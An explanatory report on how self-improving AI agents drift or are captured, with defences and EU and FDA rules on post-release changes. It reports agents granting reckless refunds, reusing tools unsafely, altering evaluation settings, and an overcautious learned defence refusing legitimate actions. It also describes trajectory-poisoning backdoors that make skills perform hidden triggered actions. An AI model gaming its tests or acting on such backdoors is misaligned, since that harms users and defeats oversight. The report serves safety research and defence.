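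Memory could change an agent suddenly, unlike self-training, which weakened the model's safety gradually. In a simulated customer service job, an agent behaved well for 50 rounds. It then granted one unreasonable refund, received a high rating, and by round 60 was giving refunds far too readily. The researchers also handwrote 40 sets of past experiences in which a questionable shortcut had earned good ratings. Leading models including GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro followed such shortcuts in more than 60% of cases on average, and never did so without the memories. Handwritten memories are weaker evidence than ones the agent gathered itself, but the researchers saw similar results in full simulations.

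The researchers tested whether agents would reuse their own tools unsafely by giving them 25 pairs of tasks. The agent could build a tool for a harmless first task and reuse it for a second one where security mattered, such as unpacking a file that might be malicious. Across eight models, agents behaved unsafely in 65.5% of the second tasks. In a separate test, the researchers hid malicious code in copies of popular software projects and asked six models to turn them into tools. The most careful model refused only 7.3% of the time.

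Simple remedies helped, but none fully restored the original behaviour. Telling the agent to treat its memories as references, not rules, raised refusals from 54.4% to 66.9%. Asking a model to check outside projects for safety raised its refusals from 7.3% to 69%. A short round of safety training after self-training recovered about 3 of the 4.5 percentage points that one model had lost on a general safety test. The models are now old, and newer ones may keep their safety training better, but the pattern appeared in systems that worked quite differently.

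### Drift and capture

Only the test with hidden malicious code involved an attacker. In the other experiments the agents drifted, meaning that their behaviour got worse because of what the loop rewarded, without anyone choosing the result. Drift differs from capture, in which a foreign operator steers the loop so that the agent serves the operator's purpose.

The two can look alike from outside. An agent that gives away refunds benefits its customers, but the customers may not have planned this. To investigate, an operator could rerun the loop from the same starting point without the suspicious records. If the paper-buying assistant still comes to prefer Supplier B, the cause is probably the firm's own score. If the preference disappears, the records caused it, and the firm should find out who supplied them. The loop involves chance, so the firm would need several reruns.

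Drift can also make capture easier. Shao and colleagues tested an agent that operates a computer by looking at the screen. After it trained on exercises matched to its own weaknesses, its rate of unsafe actions on phishing websites rose from 18.2% to 71.4%. This made it much more useful to criminals, although nobody had taught it to obey them.

### Outsiders steering the loop

In 2026 researchers began testing whether an outsider could deliberately steer an agent's self-improvement loop. Earlier attacks on long-term memory had planted text that the agent later recalled. In the new experiments, the agent also turned the outsider's material into a skill and followed it as its own working procedure.

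In *Query-Only Backdoor Attacks on Self-Evolving Skills via Trajectory Poisoning*, Luo, Wang and Shu (2026) gave the attacker only an ordinary user's access. The attacker submitted tasks, the agent did them, and a second model wrote what it learned from the records into a skill. The attacker designed the tasks so that the skill would contain a hidden trigger. When the trigger appeared in a later task, the agent would do the work correctly but also perform an extra action. The researchers used harmless actions, such as adding a code to a spreadsheet, to stand in for harmful ones, such as changing the bank account on an invoice.

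The attack was tested on two skill-learning systems with four models each. On average, the agent both completed the task and performed the extra action in 46% to 71% of triggered cases. With one of the models, the attack worked almost as well as writing the malicious rule directly into the skill. After five further updates based on harmless tasks, the success rate was still above 40%.

These are strong results for an attacker with so little access, but the test conditions favoured the attacker. Half of the 40 task records in each batch contained the trigger. When only 5 of the 40 did, the success rate fell to 39.4%. An outsider would struggle to supply even one record in eight in a service with thousands of active users. A small company's agent, or one that learns separately for each customer, would be easier to influence if the attacker could get into an account.

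Lin, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *When Experience Becomes a Backdoor*, studied an outsider who could only add practice tasks to the collection an agent learns from. A fairly simple attack succeeded 28.8% of the time on average and failed completely in three of eight settings. It failed when the malicious rule didn't get into the skill the agent learned, or when the agent didn't load that skill or didn't follow the rule. Lin and colleagues report that an attack that identifies the failing step and concentrates on it does substantially better. Their attacker could rehearse on a copy of the learning system, which is realistic for open-source systems but harder for private ones.

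Other attacks make an agent worse without making it work for the attacker, which might be enough for a competitor or a hostile state. *OEP* (2026) planted experiences that were correct in their own setting but led the agent to adopt overly general rules. *Poisoning Self-Evolving Security Policies in LLM Agents* (2026) targeted a defence that learns from the attacks it blocks. The defence correctly blocked a real attack, but learned too broad a lesson from it and then refused legitimate actions as well.

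The experiments are good evidence that an outsider can steer a self-improving agent. They are a poor guide to how often this would work in practice, because Luo et al. and Lin et al. used research systems and the attackers knew a good deal about how the agents learned.

### Tests the agent cannot edit

The Darwin Gödel Machine's missing markers show that an agent must not be able to change anything its score depends on, including the logs. According to OpenAI, agents in one of its tests altered evaluation settings in July 2026 without an outsider's direction. The safest arrangement is to run the tests on a separate machine with data the agent has never seen. *Recursive Self-Improvement on a Budget* describes AIDE², a system that keeps a rewrite of itself only after a hidden evaluation of this kind.

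Hidden tests work well against gaming but much less well against capture. One of the two systems that Luo and colleagues attacked already chose its revisions by testing them on separate tasks. The poisoned skills passed because they still did ordinary work about as well as before, and an accuracy test doesn't detect harmful behavior that nothing in the test triggers.

The tests should therefore also measure what the operator wants to preserve. The paper-buying firm could check how often each version picks each supplier, and reject any version that shifts many orders to one supplier without saving money. It should also replace the test orders regularly, since a bad change that fails at first may pass by luck after repeated attempts.

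### Approval, old versions and limits

A person who approves each change before adoption can catch things that a score misses. This is easiest when the change is in readable text, because a reviewer should be suspicious of a skill that mentions a particular supplier or an unexplained code word. It is much harder with weights, because a reviewer would see only altered numbers, and a five-hour release cycle leaves little time for other checks. Dreaming's review option is more practical because it applies to written memories and runs between sessions, when nobody is waiting for the agent to finish a task.

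Archived versions let an operator undo a bad change. As with backups of an agent's memory, the operator has to find a version from before the change and give up any real improvements made since. The Darwin Gödel Machine recorded each version's parent, which would make this search much quicker. Shao and colleagues recommend a log that nobody can alter, with known safe versions marked.

The strongest control is to limit what the self-improvement loop may change. Fan and colleagues' software blocked edits to certain parts of the model and any attempt to use the network. A firm could let its assistant improve how it reads suppliers' websites and fills in order forms, but give it no write access to the purchasing rule, the spending limit or the list of permitted suppliers, which would limit the damage a captured skill could do.

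An operator can also limit the experience an agent learns from. Luo and colleagues point out that some systems learn from all users' tasks without recording which user each task came from. Keeping each customer's records separate would stop one customer from changing another's agent. If an agent needs to learn from many people, the operator could cap how much any one account contributes.

These limits reduce performance somewhat. The Darwin Gödel Machine improved partly because it could rewrite any of its code, and nobody knew in advance which changes would help. But a business usually wants an agent to get better at a particular job, which requires far less freedom.

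### European and American rules on changes after release

Regulators usually approve a product in the form they examined. *In-Cell Learning* (2026) points out that a model's benchmark reports, security reviews and outside approvals all refer to one set of weights. If the weights change, the approvals describe a model no longer in use.

The EU AI Act addresses changes after release through the concept of a "substantial modification", which is a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects the system's compliance with the Act or alters its intended purpose. A high-risk system, such as one that ranks job applicants, must go through a new assessment after such a change. Under Article 43, if a system continues to learn after release, changes that the provider determined in advance and documented at the first assessment do not count as substantial.

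Article 15 requires developers of systems that keep learning to reduce the risk that biased outputs feed back into later learning, and to take measures against data poisoning. Under Article 25, a company that substantially modifies someone else's high-risk system takes on the provider's duties. An employer that let a recruitment agent rewrite itself in ways the provider had not planned could therefore become responsible for the agent's compliance.

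The Act originally set these rules to apply from August 2026, or from August 2027 for AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. In 2026, EU legislators agreed to postpone these dates to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, respectively.

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) already has a similar arrangement for medical devices, called a predetermined change control plan. Congress authorised these plans in December 2022, and the FDA issued final guidance on using them for AI in December 2024. The manufacturer describes the changes it intends to make, explains how it will develop and test them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new application.

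For example, a company might plan to retrain its X-ray software on images from new scanners, and promise to release a new version only if it still finds at least 95% of fractures in a test set that the developers cannot see. Retraining for a new scanner would then be routine, but using the software to look for tumours would need a new application because that is a different purpose.

Like the UN rules on vehicle updates, both systems suit a manufacturer that knows what it wants to change. No one could have listed the Darwin Gödel Machine's new features in a plan beforehand, because it developed them while it ran. A plan could still set boundaries, for example by allowing an agent to revise its tools but not its permissions or its tests.

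The rules also don't cover many agents in this field. A coding assistant is not normally a high-risk system under the EU Act, and the FDA's change control plans apply only to medical devices. Where the rules apply, they should detect drift more reliably than capture. An X-ray program that gradually misses more fractures will fail the manufacturer's test, but one that misses them only when a hidden trigger appears could pass every time.
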